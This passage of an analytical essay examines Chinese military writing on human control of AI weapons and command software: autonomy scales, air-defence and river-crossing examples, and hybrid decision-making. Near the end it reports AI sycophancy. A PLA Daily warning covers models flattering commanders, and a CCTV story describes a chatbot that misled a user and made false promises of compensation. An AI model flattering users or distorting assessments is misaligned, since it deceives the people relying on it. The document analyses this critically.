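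The best reply to the argument from art also comes from *PLA Daily*. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, an article on how intelligentized war changes thinking, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) describe a database of past wars, exercises and other missions from which software extracts lessons for any commander. They write that the art of command then stops being the sudden insight of a few geniuses and becomes a "system resource" that a force can accumulate and improve. If a system can accumulate that art, the art is a weaker reason to keep a person in the loop. Zhang and Meng do not draw that conclusion, and leave strategic judgement, the weighing of values and creative thinking to people. Their database would also hold mostly exercises and other armies' campaigns, so it would have little of what the PLA most needs. AlphaGo's victory, which Li Minghai cites, does not settle the matter either,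 because Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. The argument from art is still a good reason to keep a general in charge of a campaign, but it is a poor reason to keep an operator approving shots at incoming missiles, because those decisions do not call for art.

Of the arguments for human control, accountability applies furthest down the chain of command. It holds that a person must make the final decision because someone must answer for a wrongful killing or a lost battle, and a machine can neither reflect on its conduct nor bear punishment. The article of 31 December 2024 relied on this reasoning. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), on how commanders should meet the challenge of algorithms, repeated it in *PLA Daily* this month, listing "ultimate responsibility" among the things that only human judgement can supply. Lim found a 2025 article that made the same point about the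 risks of war, and notes that the newspaper defends human command far more often in such professional terms than by appeal to Party control.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, however. Responsibility can attach to the officer who wrote the rules or switched on the automatic mode, as it does with a minefield. That requires a named person and a record, which Sheng, Liang and Song's traceable systems might supply, but it does not require approval for each shot. Requiring approval can even make matters worse if the operator takes the blame for an assessment that he or she could not check. The South China Morning Post reported that *PLA Daily* had warned of a related danger from AI that tells its users what they want to hear and even endorses blatant errors. A commander with such an assistant would formally make every decision but might receive little honest advice.

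### An air-defence battery facing a salvo

The three positions lead to different results when a battery must defend against many targets at once. The ship's gun described earlier ran out of time because its target was fast, but a land-based battery can face more missiles than its operators can attend to, even when the missiles are slow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a battery guards an air base against 24 cruise missiles flying at 250 metres a second. Its radar detects them 30 kilometres out, two minutes from impact, and it must launch its interceptors before the missiles come within five kilometres, which leaves 100 seconds. A 25th object on the screen is a Chinese fighter returning low with a broken identification transponder.

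If one operator takes ten seconds to check and approve each target, the battery can engage ten of the 25 before time runs out, and at least 14 missiles get through. Three operators at separate consoles could check all 25, so individual approval is workable if the PLA pays for enough trained people, but a few dozen cheap decoys would exceed their capacity. One operator could also approve all 25 objects with one button. A person would then be formally in the loop, but nobody would have looked at the fighter. The article of 31 December 2024 used this kind of weapon as support, stating that even autonomous missile defence "typically" relies on human operators for final decisions. The word "typically" leaves room for exceptions, and a heavy salvo is the obvious candidate.

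When the battery fires by itself under one operator's supervision, it launches an interceptor at every missile, but the operator has four seconds per object to notice that one of them is friendly. Sheng, Liang and Song's rule about low confidence is the most useful proposal here. If the software has high confidence about 23 objects and low confidence about two, the operator can spend 50 seconds on each of the two. The rule fails if the software misidentifies the fighter with high confidence, since nothing then prompts a review. It also fails if the enemy makes every missile look doubtful, because all 25 decisions return to the operator. Sheng, Liang and Song warn of attacks that mislead a machine's perception, so an enemy could plausibly try to cause either failure.

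Because nobody can intervene, the outcome depends on rules an officer wrote weeks before. If the rule is to fire at anything low, fast and without a transponder signal, the system destroys the fighter. Under a looser rule the fighter survives, but so might a missile that imitates a friendly signal. The officer has to choose which error to risk without seeing either object, and as "final arbiter" can only investigate afterwards. Accepting the risk to the fighter may still be the right choice on the day of the salvo, since losing one fighter is less serious than losing an air base.

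On a quiet night, the same battery might face a single unidentified aircraft instead of a salvo. The operator then has 100 seconds for one decision and can use them to telephone the airfield. Speed and numbers are no reason to remove the person in this case, and a mistaken shot could start a war.

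## Autonomy levels for uncrewed systems in Chinese military and industry texts

An autonomy scale grades what a machine can do, such as planning a route, recognizing a target or cooperating with other machines, whereas a loop position describes what it may do without human approval. An operator could switch an air-defence battery to automatic fire in a second, which would change its loop position but not the capability of its radar and software. Chinese engineers have published autonomy scales since at least 2011, and a reader who sees "fully autonomous" on one of them can easily mistake it to mean that nobody has to approve an attack.

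A machine can be highly capable but have little permission to act on its own, or the reverse. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. In an article on Israeli models, the Shanghai newspaper 新民晚报 (2025) described the Harpy as "fire and forget". Its crew enters coordinates before launch, and it flies there, circles and follows an enemy radar's signal to the source. The newspaper ranked the Rotem as more advanced, but the Rotem gives its operator more control, with a two-way data link that lets the operator recall it in flight or send it to another target.

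### A scored scale for attack drones

Yan and Liu (2023), in *基于组合赋权的对地攻击无人机自主能力云模型评价*, divided ground-attack drones into five levels of autonomous capability. They intended a drone's rating to help in adjusting its autonomy on complex missions, so the rating could influence how much authority a commander grants it. Both work at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, but their paper is a research proposal, not an air force rule.

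At level I, a single drone flies a preprogrammed mission against a specific ground target. A level II drone also adapts its flight and assesses the damage it has done, and a level III drone replans its route in the air and evades some threats. At level IV, several drones cooperate, and a lead aircraft assigns tactical decisions. Level V is a fully autonomous swarm. Yan and Liu write that the lowest three levels describe existing drones, and they call the top two a "reasonable conception" (合理构想).

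To place a drone, they mark it out of 100 on 19 abilities, grouped under sensing, planning, combat, safety management and learning. The total is a weighted average:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₉x₁₉

Each x is the average mark from 15 experts for one ability, and each w is that ability's weight. Roughly a quarter of the weighting comes from experts' opinions about which abilities matter, and the rest from a statistical measure of how the drones' figures vary. Yan and Liu then compare the total and the spread of the marks with a band for each level. Three test drones scored 63.0, 31.8 and 18.9, which put them at levels III, II and I. Yan and Liu do not name the drones, but their dimensions and weights match those of the American MQ-9B, MQ-1C and MQ-1, so the scores are probably not for Chinese equipment.

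A drone's level is a poor guide to who or what makes its decisions, because tactical decision-making counts for only about 3 per cent of the total score. Flight, penetration of defences, attack, communications and survivability together count for about 24 per cent. Software that raised a drone's mark for tactical decisions from zero to 100 would add about three points to its total, and even the narrowest level is ten points wide.

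Yan and Liu argue that machines can imitate behaviour within rules but lack human value judgement, so the final decision belongs to people even at "full autonomy". Their diagram of a drone's control cycle includes a human decision and a check of authority, but neither is among the 19 abilities, so a drone that waits for approval can have the same score as one that does not. Their level V also assigns "strategic decisions" to the swarm. This is consistent with people making the final decision only if their authority covers the mission as a whole, and the same condition applies to the "final control" demanded in the *PLA Daily* article of 12 November. Yan and Liu do not specify which decision they reserve for people.

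An earlier paper from the same group, *Autonomous capability evaluation of ground-attack UAV based on improved Hopfield neural network* (Feng, Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2021), graded drones on perception, decision-making, behaviour and safety, emphasising onboard equipment. The 2023 scale added learning to these criteria.

### Scales for boats and for pilots' skills

Jin, Wang, Yi and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, proposed five autonomy levels for uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles in *海上无人装备关键技术与智能演进展望* (2018). At level 1, the craft can choose the best rudder angle, but a person identifies targets and gives the orders. A level 2 craft recognizes targets and completes its task alone, though its base can take over by remote control at any time. Craft work in formation at level 3 and learn during missions at level 4. At level 5, they adapt quickly to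 unfamiliar battles and advise the commander. Jin and colleagues placed the Chinese and foreign craft of 2018 between levels 2 and 3.

They are clear about who steers but do not discuss who approves an attack, although they expect future formations to carry out tasks that include tracking and counterattack. The omission matters most at level 4, where a craft responds to an unfamiliar event by trying something and adjusting its behaviour according to the result. Jin and colleagues warn that a wrong attempt could destroy the craft along with everything it has learned, and they recommend that craft share their results constantly. They do not consider that a wrong attempt could also harm others, for example by sinking a fishing boat.

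In *无人机自主控制等级及其系统结构研究*, Chen, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2011), of Beihang University and the state aircraft maker AVIC, graded drones by how much of a pilot's intelligent behaviour each could take over. Such a definition covers the pilot's skills but not the orders that tell a pilot when to fire.

### What the Chinese scales borrow

Chen and colleagues adapted the autonomous control levels (ACL), a scale that the US Air Force Research Laboratory devised in 2002. Its ten levels follow the OODA loop and run from remote control to full autonomy. Chen and colleagues removed level 8, distributed control, because they did not consider it an intelligent activity, and renamed the levels after their military uses.

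Yan and Liu also drew on the ACL, and their progression from one drone to several and then to a swarm resembles it. They complained that foreign scales follow the development of technology more than the difficulty of missions and describe each level too roughly. Their interest in mission difficulty could have come from the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), produced by a group that NIST, the US standards institute, convened. ALFUS rates a machine on the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its surroundings and its independence from people.

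Their remaining model, levels of automation (LOA), covers authority. The best-known version, which the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time, and at level 10 it ignores the person. These three levels are close to the three loop positions. Yan and Liu left authority out of their criteria. They also mention a four-level model of authority between people and machines, but do not list it among the scales they drew on.

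A newer American scale may have influenced China's defence industry. Liu Tong, Dou and Wang (2024), of the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, reviewed foreign scales in *无人机自主性评估架构发展综述* and urged China to build its own, using the viewpoints of both "engineers" and "combatants". Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022) had derived five levels for the US Air Force from the same two viewpoints in *Beyond Pixie Dust*. In August 2022, the Taiwanese defence ministry journal 國防譯粹 published a Chinese translation of an article on those levels. The shared viewpoints suggest borrowing but do not prove it.

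| Authors and institution | Levels | Criteria | Foreign models | Who authorizes an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Liu, PLA Air Force Engineering University | I: simple planned mission; II: complex planned mission; III: real-time planning; IV: several drones cooperating; V: fully autonomous swarm | Weighted score for 19 abilities | ACL, ALFUS, LOA | A person, as a principle that does not affect the level |
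| Jin and colleagues, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 1: remote control; 2: single-craft autonomy; 3: cooperation; 4: self-learning; 5: intelligent confrontation | Tasks the craft can perform | None adopted; offered as an alternative to US Navy classes based on size and use | Not stated |
| Chen and colleagues, Beihang University and AVIC | American levels without level 8, renamed | Pilot behaviour the drone can replace | ACL | Not part of the definition |

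### No public military standard

No PLA standard that grades the autonomy of weapons appears to be public. The armed forces have their own standards and restrict many of them, so one may exist. There is no sign of an agreed scale in published research. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Review of UAV Autonomous Grade Evaluation*, still found it difficult to develop criteria and methods for grading autonomy. Hu, Shu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *无人机自主控制等级划分标准研究综述*, described the existing classifications as inconsistent and called for a common one, largely for the sake of the civil drone industry. Without a common scale, "level 4" in a Chinese paper or brochure means little unless the reader knows which scale it uses.

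In *无人机蜂群综合试验标准研究*, He, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment, an aviation standards institute, proposed a framework of standards for testing drone swarms. In September 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, issued *无人系统协同感知、决策与控制 效能评估* (2025), a standard for evaluating how effectively uncrewed systems sense, decide and control together. It is a "group standard" (团体标准), which organizations adopt voluntarily. Effectiveness does not imply autonomy, since a system can be effective with a person approving every action.

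Civil drones may have an international autonomy scale sooner. A 2024 proposal at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out six levels, from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy), according to how people and machines divide the work. Britain's standards body, BSI, published a draft for comment in May, *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)* (2026). These levels depend on the human role, but only in controlling flight.

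### The loitering-munition launcher at Zhuhai

An uncrewed vehicle promoted for the Zhuhai air show, which opens on 7 December 2026, can be placed at the bottom of one autonomy scale and near the top of another. *采用新能源动力、可联网智能作战，细看航展“无人军团”* (Diao, 2026), a report for the state-run China News Service, describes a tracked export vehicle that carries dozens of light loitering munitions in launch tubes and can fire them in quick succession, like a rocket launcher. The munitions then circle for a time within a range of ten-odd kilometres and "autonomously search for and attack" (自主搜索、攻击) enemy targets. The vehicle also carries a remote-controlled 12.7 mm machine gun for self-defence. A person presumably fires the gun, while the munitions may not need anyone's approval to attack.

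Diao was relaying promoters' claims about the vehicle, and the report leaves out who authorizes an attack. The phrase could describe munitions that choose their own targets, or munitions that find candidates, wait for an operator to pick one, and then steer themselves into it. The levels below are therefore based on two assumptions about what the munitions can do, not on measured performance.

| Scale | Each munition searches a programmed area and attacks alone | Munitions share data and divide the targets |
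|---|---|---|
| Yan and Liu, I to V | I | IV or V |
| Jin and colleagues, 1 to 5, applied by analogy | 2, if a person can take over | 3 |
| ACL, 1 to 10, which Chen and colleagues adapted | 4 or lower | 5 or higher |
| ISO proposal, 0 to 5, for civil flight control | At or near 5 | At or near 5 |
| LOA, 1 to 10 | 5 if a person approves each attack, 7 or higher if nobody can object | The same |

ALFUS rates a system separately on independence from people, mission complexity, and surroundings instead of assigning it a single level. A munition attacking alone would rate high on independence and low on mission complexity, and its rating for surroundings would depend on whether it was searching for targets in a desert or a city.

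Yan and Liu's scale gives the most misleading result. A munition that selects and attacks a target without human approval could be at level I, two levels below the drone that matches the MQ-9B, whose crew decides whether to fire each missile. Several munitions that shared data would be at level IV or V even if an operator had to approve every dive. On Jin and colleagues' scale, level 2 requires that a person can take over, so a munition without a data link could have every other ability required at that level and still not qualify.

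Other advertisements are no clearer. *航天科工全域攻防装备五大体系亮相中国航展* (Fu 2026, *Science and Technology Daily*) reports that the state missile maker CASIC is showing a new loitering munition, the CM-501X/M, that can fight "independently" (独立作战) or together with others. It uses the same words for the HQ-17AE/G, an air-defence vehicle with a crew, where "independently" means without other units, not without people. *Feilong‑60A, China's rocket‑launched 'Thinking Swarm' for deep precision fires* (Roukoz 2026) calls a comparable munition from the arms maker Norinco "semi-autonomous", which does not specify which tasks a person performs.

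To find out whether a person is in, on or out of the loop with the Zhuhai munitions, a buyer would have to ask whether they have a data link, whether they need confirmation before diving, and who sets the search area and the list of permitted targets. Chinese researchers have simulated an attack in which nobody could intervene. In *无通信条件下基于视觉毁伤评估的弹群对地目标自主攻击决策* (2024), a group of loitering munitions attacks moving, well-defended ground targets without any communications. Each munition uses a neural network to recognize a target from its camera image and assess the damage. It looks again during its final approach, decides whether to continue, and aims for a part that others have not yet hit. In the simulation, the group destroyed the targets and wasted fewer munitions. If a real group worked this way, people would be out of the loop from launch, whatever autonomy level the group was assigned.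 It would also raise the question of whether a person can end the attack, which is central to China's diplomatic definition of an autonomous weapon.

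## Human-machine hybrid intelligence as a model of command decisions

Loop positions and autonomy levels give the person and the machine separate roles, in which the machine acts and the person approves, watches or is absent. In human-machine hybrid intelligence (人机混合智能), human judgement and machine computation jointly produce one decision. PLA authors apply this model mostly to commanders and their staffs, who may have hours or days to plan, and less to operators with seconds to approve a shot. They have developed it largely in signed newspaper articles, which are poor evidence of how any PLA headquarters works.

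### What makes a decision hybrid

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river. If software lists the bridges that can carry its tanks and the commander picks one, that is decision support, because the software supplies facts and the commander does the reasoning. If software reroutes the supply trucks around a blocked road without anyone's approval, that is automation. If a drone flies ahead of the tanks to look at the far bank, crewed and uncrewed vehicles are working as a team, though a person may still be making every decision. The decision becomes hybrid when an exchange between the commander and the software produces a plan that neither would have produced alone. For example, the commander proposes a northern crossing, the software calculates that the enemy expects one there and suggests a southern site, and the commander rejects the southern road because it passes a hospital.

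Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen distinguished decision support from the hybrid model in *PLA Daily* in January 2020. They wrote that command systems are "external tools of the human brain" in informatized war, but that in intelligentized war they become an extension of the brain and merge with it into a "command brain" (指挥大脑). Iida (2022) reviewed their article, among many others, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, written for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.

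Two *PLA Daily* articles from this autumn fall on different sides of that line. Yang Lan, writing on 20 October about joint operations planning, calls machine intelligence a force that is always instrumental, auxiliary and executive (工具性、辅助性、执行性力量). Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, writing on 24 November, write that thinking is passing from an individual brain to a "human-machine fusion" (人机融合体). By this standard, Yang describes very good decision support, and only Zhang and Meng describe a hybrid. But Yang also calls for the deep fusion of human wisdom and computing power, so a keyword search would group the two articles together.

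When Iida surveyed the vocabulary, PLA authors were already using at least three terms for the same kind of human-machine cooperation, which Iida translates as "joint decision making" (人机共同决策), "mixed decisions" (人机混合决定) and "joint decisions" (人机共同决定). Iida took the lack of a fixed term as a sign that the authors had not agreed on how to divide the work between humans and machines. That is a reasonable inference, though terminology in newspaper essays is often loose even when their authors agree.

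### The debt to Qian Xuesen

The model may have its origins in the work of Qian Xuesen (1911–2009), an engineer who helped found China's missile programme. From 1990 Qian promoted "comprehensive integration from the qualitative to the quantitative" (从定性到定量综合集成法), a method for problems too complex to describe with a single equation, such as economic reform. A group of experts pools its experience to form a hypothesis. Analysts turn the hypothesis into a model and run it on computers with the available data. The experts then criticize the results, change the hypothesis or the model, and repeat the process until they trust them.

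Zhang and Meng's formula for dividing the work is 人脑定性、机器定量 (the human brain does the qualitative part and the machine the quantitative part). It uses the same pair of terms as Qian's title, but 定性 and 定量 are ordinary words in Chinese science, and neither Yang nor Zhang and Meng mention Qian or his method. *Between the Human and the Machinic* (2025), a book chapter on Qian's ideas about human and machine thinking, gives another reason for caution. It describes how textbooks are now starting to write Qian's cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, into the history of Chinese AI after the fact, and warns against taking its significance there for granted. Qian's influence is plausible, since he spent decades in China's defence science establishment, but the articles show only a resemblance.

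Qian's method also differs from the command process in the PLA articles in ways that matter in war. Qian used a group of experts who could disagree with one another, while the PLA articles mostly describe a single commander. The experts could repeat the process until they were satisfied, which a commander under fire cannot do. In Qian's method, people proposed ideas and the computer tested them, whereas in much of the PLA literature the software produces the candidate plans and a person tests them.

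### Who does what, from first report to last correction

Zhang and Meng give software most of the first task, understanding the situation. Algorithms link electromagnetic, network and other data within seconds, rate each report for reliability and timeliness, and screen out what they class as noise. The commander receives a cleaned and ranked intelligence product instead of raw data, along with a continuously updated "battlefield movie" (战场电影) with probabilities attached. Zhang and Meng describe this as a change from what people can understand to what machines can calculate (由"看得懂"拓展为"算得出").

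Yang is less consistent about assessing the battlefield situation (战场态势研判). Yang lists it among the creative tasks that depend on human values and experience, but elsewhere in the same article wants planners to rely on an "intelligent situation-assessment system" (智能态势研判系统) to identify core targets, key enemy fire positions and weak points in the defence. A planner could reconcile the two by letting software find the targets and having a person work out what the enemy intends, but Yang does not draw that distinction.

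People set the aims before any options are generated. In Yang's scheme they do this before the war, when they also prepare an overall plan, detailed phases, fallback plans and basic rules for each scenario. Zhang and Meng focus more on what happens once fighting starts. In their account, software quickly lists the possible plans, and a commander gives the system a first intuition to analyze. The system's answer may completely contradict that intuition, or may be a plan the commander had never considered. They see this as the main benefit, because it breaks an individual's habits of thought.

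In both articles, the machine runs the simulations. Yang's software tests the rival plans against one another and measures their risks. Zhang and Meng's uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to estimate how likely the enemy is to take each of several actions. Commanders then spread their forces according to those odds instead of relying on one prediction. 張志威 (2026), in *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, a Taiwanese navy journal article on PLA wargaming, writes that two Chinese AI decision systems, 戰顱 ("war skull") and 先知 ("prophet"), fill in missing parts of the battlefield picture well enough to expose forces that Taiwan is trying to hide. The article argues for more Taiwanese spending on countermeasures, so this claim is better evidence of Taiwanese worry than of how well the systems work.

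Yang insists that people hold final approval of the plan and make all decisions on major risks. Zhang and Meng want a satisfactory plan (满意解) rather than the best one, because on a fast-changing battlefield the best plan may have changed by the time anyone finds it. The system estimates each plan's chances and costs, and the most adaptable plan is selected. The subject of the Chinese sentence describing the selection is 战场认知 ("battlefield cognition"), not a person, so it is unclear who selects the plan. Zhang and Meng's formula reserves strategic judgement and the weighing of values for people, which suggests that a person does, at least for large decisions.

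The two articles say little about orders. Yang assigns standardized procedures to software, presumably including much of the paperwork that turns a plan into instructions. Zhang and Meng's system makes some orders unnecessary, because individual soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command posts all observe and judge for themselves and share the results instead of waiting for instructions. If the enemy destroys a command post, the rest of the system can keep a basic decision cycle going.

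Software has the most freedom when making adjustments during the battle. Yang lets it change tactics but not aims. Zhang and Meng's system also corrects the basis of its judgements when events prove it wrong. Like the online updates that Sheng, Liang and Song propose, these corrections make a commander's experience of the system out of date.

### Which commanders keep the decision

Yang's subject is joint planning, which takes place well above a brigade. In Iida's survey, the most detailed account of who decides at each level comes from Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences, who wrote in *PLA Daily* in April 2019. They divided command into three levels:

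- At the tactical level, they expected AI to take the central role, including choosing targets and permitting attacks. They wanted AI to have command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, where human reactions are too slow. People would keep direct command in politically sensitive cases, for special objectives and in complex surroundings.
- At the campaign level, people could hand over part of the planning, target selection and allocation of resources.
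- At the strategic level, people would decide when to start and stop fighting and would control weapons that cause mass casualties. AI would only assist, however good it became.

Yang's article, published seven years later, also keeps human authority at the top and loosens it further down, but Yang loosens only the authority to adjust plans, whereas Yuan and colleagues loosen the authority to attack. Li Minghai did not consider the hybrid the final form. Li listed three kinds of "intelligentized decisions". In the first, people and machines share the work. In the second, a "cloud brain" links scattered units. The third is command by neural networks without people, which Li forecast in the article described earlier and thought might extend to strategic decisions.

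Iida concluded that most PLA authors expected people and AI to complement each other, that the view that people should have the final say at high levels was firmly entrenched, and that there was no consensus on the rest. The study is older than its publication date suggests. It first appeared in Japanese in October 2020, and nearly all the articles it discusses date from 2018 to early 2020. Zhang and Meng's commander can consult a large AI model trained on past wars and exercises, which was not a practical prospect when those articles were written. Yet the disagreement Iida found persists in this autumn's articles.

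A textbook would be better evidence of an agreed position. According to Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, the National Defense University's 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* treats human-machine collaboration as a way to decide better than the enemy. Mayer adds that the textbook presents AI as a means of speeding up centralized decisions, not delegating them. If so, its position is quite different from Zhang and Meng's network of units that think for themselves. But Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration, does not quote the textbook and cites another scholar's article for this claim. The general point about collaboration is credible because it matches so much other PLA writing, but the claim about centralization needs a better source.

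### A brigade commander and three ranked plans

A commander who chooses among options made by a machine may decide very little, because the software has already selected the data, drawn up the plans, estimated their chances of success and ranked them. American writers have noticed the same problem in their own forces. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an article for the US National Defense University, describe AI systems that determine which data are "viable and valuable" and present commanders with "actionable options", as quoted in Small Wars Journal.

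For example, suppose the commander of the brigade at the river has 20 minutes to choose a crossing, and the software offers three plans. It scores each plan out of 100 for its chance of success, its speed and how well it avoids losses, then combines the scores using weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. All the numbers are invented.

| Plan | Success | Speed | Low losses | Total | Total if speed counts 10% and losses 40% |
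|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road bridge in the town, tonight | 72 | 90 | 40 | 71 | 61 |
| Ford upstream, tomorrow morning | 68 | 60 | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Pontoon bridge downstream, tomorrow night | 60 | 40 | 90 | 60 | 70 |

The commander picks the road bridge because it has the highest total. This formally meets Yang's standard, because a person set the aim, a machine ran the simulation and a person decided. But moving 20 percentage points of weight from speed to losses would reverse the plans' ranking. Whoever set the weights, perhaps an engineer years earlier, had more influence on the outcome than the commander. The four-point gap between the first two plans' chances may also be meaningless if the software's estimates are routinely off by ten points.

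The table has no column for harm to civilians, although the top plan sends tanks through a town at night. It also omits a railway bridge. A scout reported that the bridge was still standing, but the software rated the report unreliable and filtered it out. The commander can correct the first omission just by knowing that people live in the town, which is the kind of value judgement that Yang and Zhang and Meng both reserve for people. The second is much harder to correct, because nothing on the screen shows that a plan is missing.

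A commander can still make a real decision here. It would take a few minutes to ask for the weights, change them and run the plans again, or to ask which reports the software discarded. The commander could also choose the ford against the ranking, but would then have to explain a failure that could otherwise be blamed on the ranking. Over time, this would push cautious officers towards the top-ranked plan.

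One way to measure how much commanders contribute is to count how often they choose a plan other than the one the software ranks first. If they choose the first plan in 96 exercises out of 100, they changed the decision in four. They could be rubber-stamping, or the software could be good and the four exceptions the important ones. Examiners could tell the difference by putting a bad plan at the top of some lists and counting how many commanders catch it.

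The PLA accounts also leave unclear who would decide on the brigade's river crossing. Yuan and colleagues would treat it as tactical and give AI the central role, unless the town makes the surroundings complex enough for a person to take direct command. Under Yang's scheme, the crossing might be a "key plan" that a person must approve or a tactical detail that software may change. If a theatre commander approved the overall operation, the PLA could truthfully describe all of it as a human decision, even if no one at the brigade had seriously considered the ford.

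### Flattery, dependence and lost skill

The commander may have the opposite problem if the software is too agreeable. The *PLA Daily* warning mentioned earlier, published on 9 June 2026, was about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that the writer called it a "severe threat", thought it far more dangerous in the military than in daily life, and attributed it to the way developers train models on human feedback. The writer argued that sycophantic software strengthens users' prejudices, traps them in "information cocoons", and confirms choices they have already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. The writer expected more miscalculation, losses and collateral damage as the PLA brings generative AI into command, intelligence and wargaming, and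 called for action to prevent this.

The day before, the state broadcaster had covered the civilian version of the problem in CCTV News' *如何避免AI大模型"顺着你说"？* (2026). In it, a man from Hebei describes losing 600 yuan by following a chatbot's advice on changing a flight. The chatbot promised to compensate him, asked for his payment code, and finally drafted a lawsuit against itself. Tian Tian, who works in AI security, said that models rarely get clear facts wrong, such as whether the Sun or the Moon is nearer the Earth, but lean towards the user's preference when a question is ambiguous. Command decisions such as where to cross a river are ambiguous in this way. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that developers could reduce the flattery but probably not eliminate it while they train models on human feedback.

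That explanation suggests the danger does not extend to a wargaming program that learns by winning simulated battles, which may still be wrong but has no user to please. The risk arises when a language model summarizes the program's results for the commander. If the brigade commander mentions a preference for the road bridge, the model might describe a 72 per cent chance as "strong" and leave out the town. Zhang and Meng's procedure invites this because the commander submits an intuition for analysis. Having the software present its plans first would avoid flattery but let the software frame the choice. Neither article discusses this trade-off.

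PLA writers have written more about the weakness of unaided commanders than about the effects of aiding them. A signed-opinion page in *PLA Daily* (2021) called decisions that rest on a commander's experience alone "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). Yang wants software to take over routine staff work so that people can concentrate on creative planning. But officers learn to judge a plan partly by doing that routine work. A captain who has calculated how long 100 vehicles need to cross a ford will notice when the software's figure looks wrong. Zhang and Meng add that advantage will no longer come from richer experience but from having the better cognitive system. If the PLA acted on this, its officers would have less reason to acquire the experience they need to reject a bad list. The *PLA Daily* article of 3 December on commanders' abilities argues instead for meeting the challenge of algorithms by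 strengthening what people do better, especially understanding complex situations and seeing into the nature of war.

Yang offers the most concrete safeguards, calling for explainable, traceable algorithms, tests before a system enters service, and monitoring for skewed data and failing algorithms, partly because an enemy might corrupt the system. Yang also wants rules on where decision aids may operate, how much authority they have and who is responsible for the results. Explainable software would help the brigade commander by showing the weights, but it would reveal the railway bridge only if it also recorded what it had filtered out and the commander had time to read that record. The experts in the CCTV report recommend asking the software neutral questions and checking its replies against other sources. A headquarters could do both easily, though junior staff may find it hard to ask a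 neutral question after the general has announced a preference.

A stricter procedure would protect against both flattery and framing. The commander writes down a preferred plan before seeing the software's list, the software produces its list without access to that plan, and the staff compare the two. If both choose the road bridge, the agreement is some evidence for that choice, and if they differ, the staff can spend the remaining minutes on the differences. Like Qian's method, this makes people commit to an idea before the machine tests it. It takes perhaps five of the commander's 20 minutes, and a headquarters with only two minutes would probably drop the procedure first.

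## Machine-speed decisions and authority given in advance

PLA authors who want software to decide more usually appeal to speed. Spelled out, their reasoning is:

1. AI shortens the OODA loop.
2. The side with the shorter loop wins.
3. People are the slowest part of the loop.
4. People must therefore step back from it.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true of the same decision. They are true of a ship's gun facing fast missiles, but they are much weaker for a campaign that lasts weeks.

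### The battlefield singularity

Some PLA thinkers, including Chen Hanghui, made the boldest version of the argument early on. According to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report based on Chinese-language sources, they expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which human cognition could no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat. The term recalls the "technological singularity", a hypothetical moment when AI surpasses human intelligence in general, but the battlefield version requires only that a machine be faster than a person at a particular task.

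Combat becomes too fast for human decisions at different times for different tasks. Warships have carried guns with an automatic mode for decades because crews could not react to missiles in time, while a staff planning a landing can still keep up with its enemy.

Kania also forecast that the PLA might be less averse than the US armed forces to taking people out of the loop, and less constrained by legal and ethical concerns. But Kania noted that the PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy and that its technical and command officers probably disagreed. The forecast is now nine years old, and later surveys of Chinese writing found more worry about unreliable weapons than the forecast implied.

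### How much AI shortens the loop

Chinese authors inside and outside the PLA accept that AI speeds up the OODA loop. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two civilian scholars of international relations, argue in the journal 国际政治研究 that by speeding up this loop, which they call the "Boyd cycle", AI helps a force gain the advantage over its enemy.

In May 2021, a writer in *PLA Daily* put the length of the OODA cycle at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that both found and struck targets made the cycle almost instantaneous. The writer concluded that war was entering an age of "instant kills" (秒杀).

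The figures probably do not measure the same thing. Three days is roughly how long the American-led coalition took in 1991 to plan and issue a day's air attacks, whereas 19 minutes appears to be the time from spotting one target to hitting it. The series is also poor evidence about AI, since most of the fall came before 2003 and resulted from better sensors and data links. The near-instant strikes of 2020 did not require taking people out of the decision to fire either. The best-known drone in that war, the Turkish TB2, has a remote crew that decides when to fire, and it can strike quickly because it carries both the camera and the missile.

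### Speed in a battle and speed in a campaign

In a duel, the faster side usually wins. If two missile batteries detect each other at the same moment and one fires ten seconds earlier, the slower one may never fire. But this advantage depends on the faster side being right about its target. In *辩证看待精确指挥*, a signed *PLA Daily* article on precise command, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao (2026) warn that a flood of information can create new forms of the fog of war. They still want commanders to act on incomplete information, because an opportunity may be gone before the situation is clear.

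Campaigns depend less on the speed of any one decision. Suppose a landing takes ten days to prepare, mostly loading ships and moving fuel, and software cuts the planning from six hours to a few minutes. That saves about 2.5 per cent of the preparation time. The saving matters much more once fighting starts and the staff has to revise the plan every day, because six hours is a quarter of each day.

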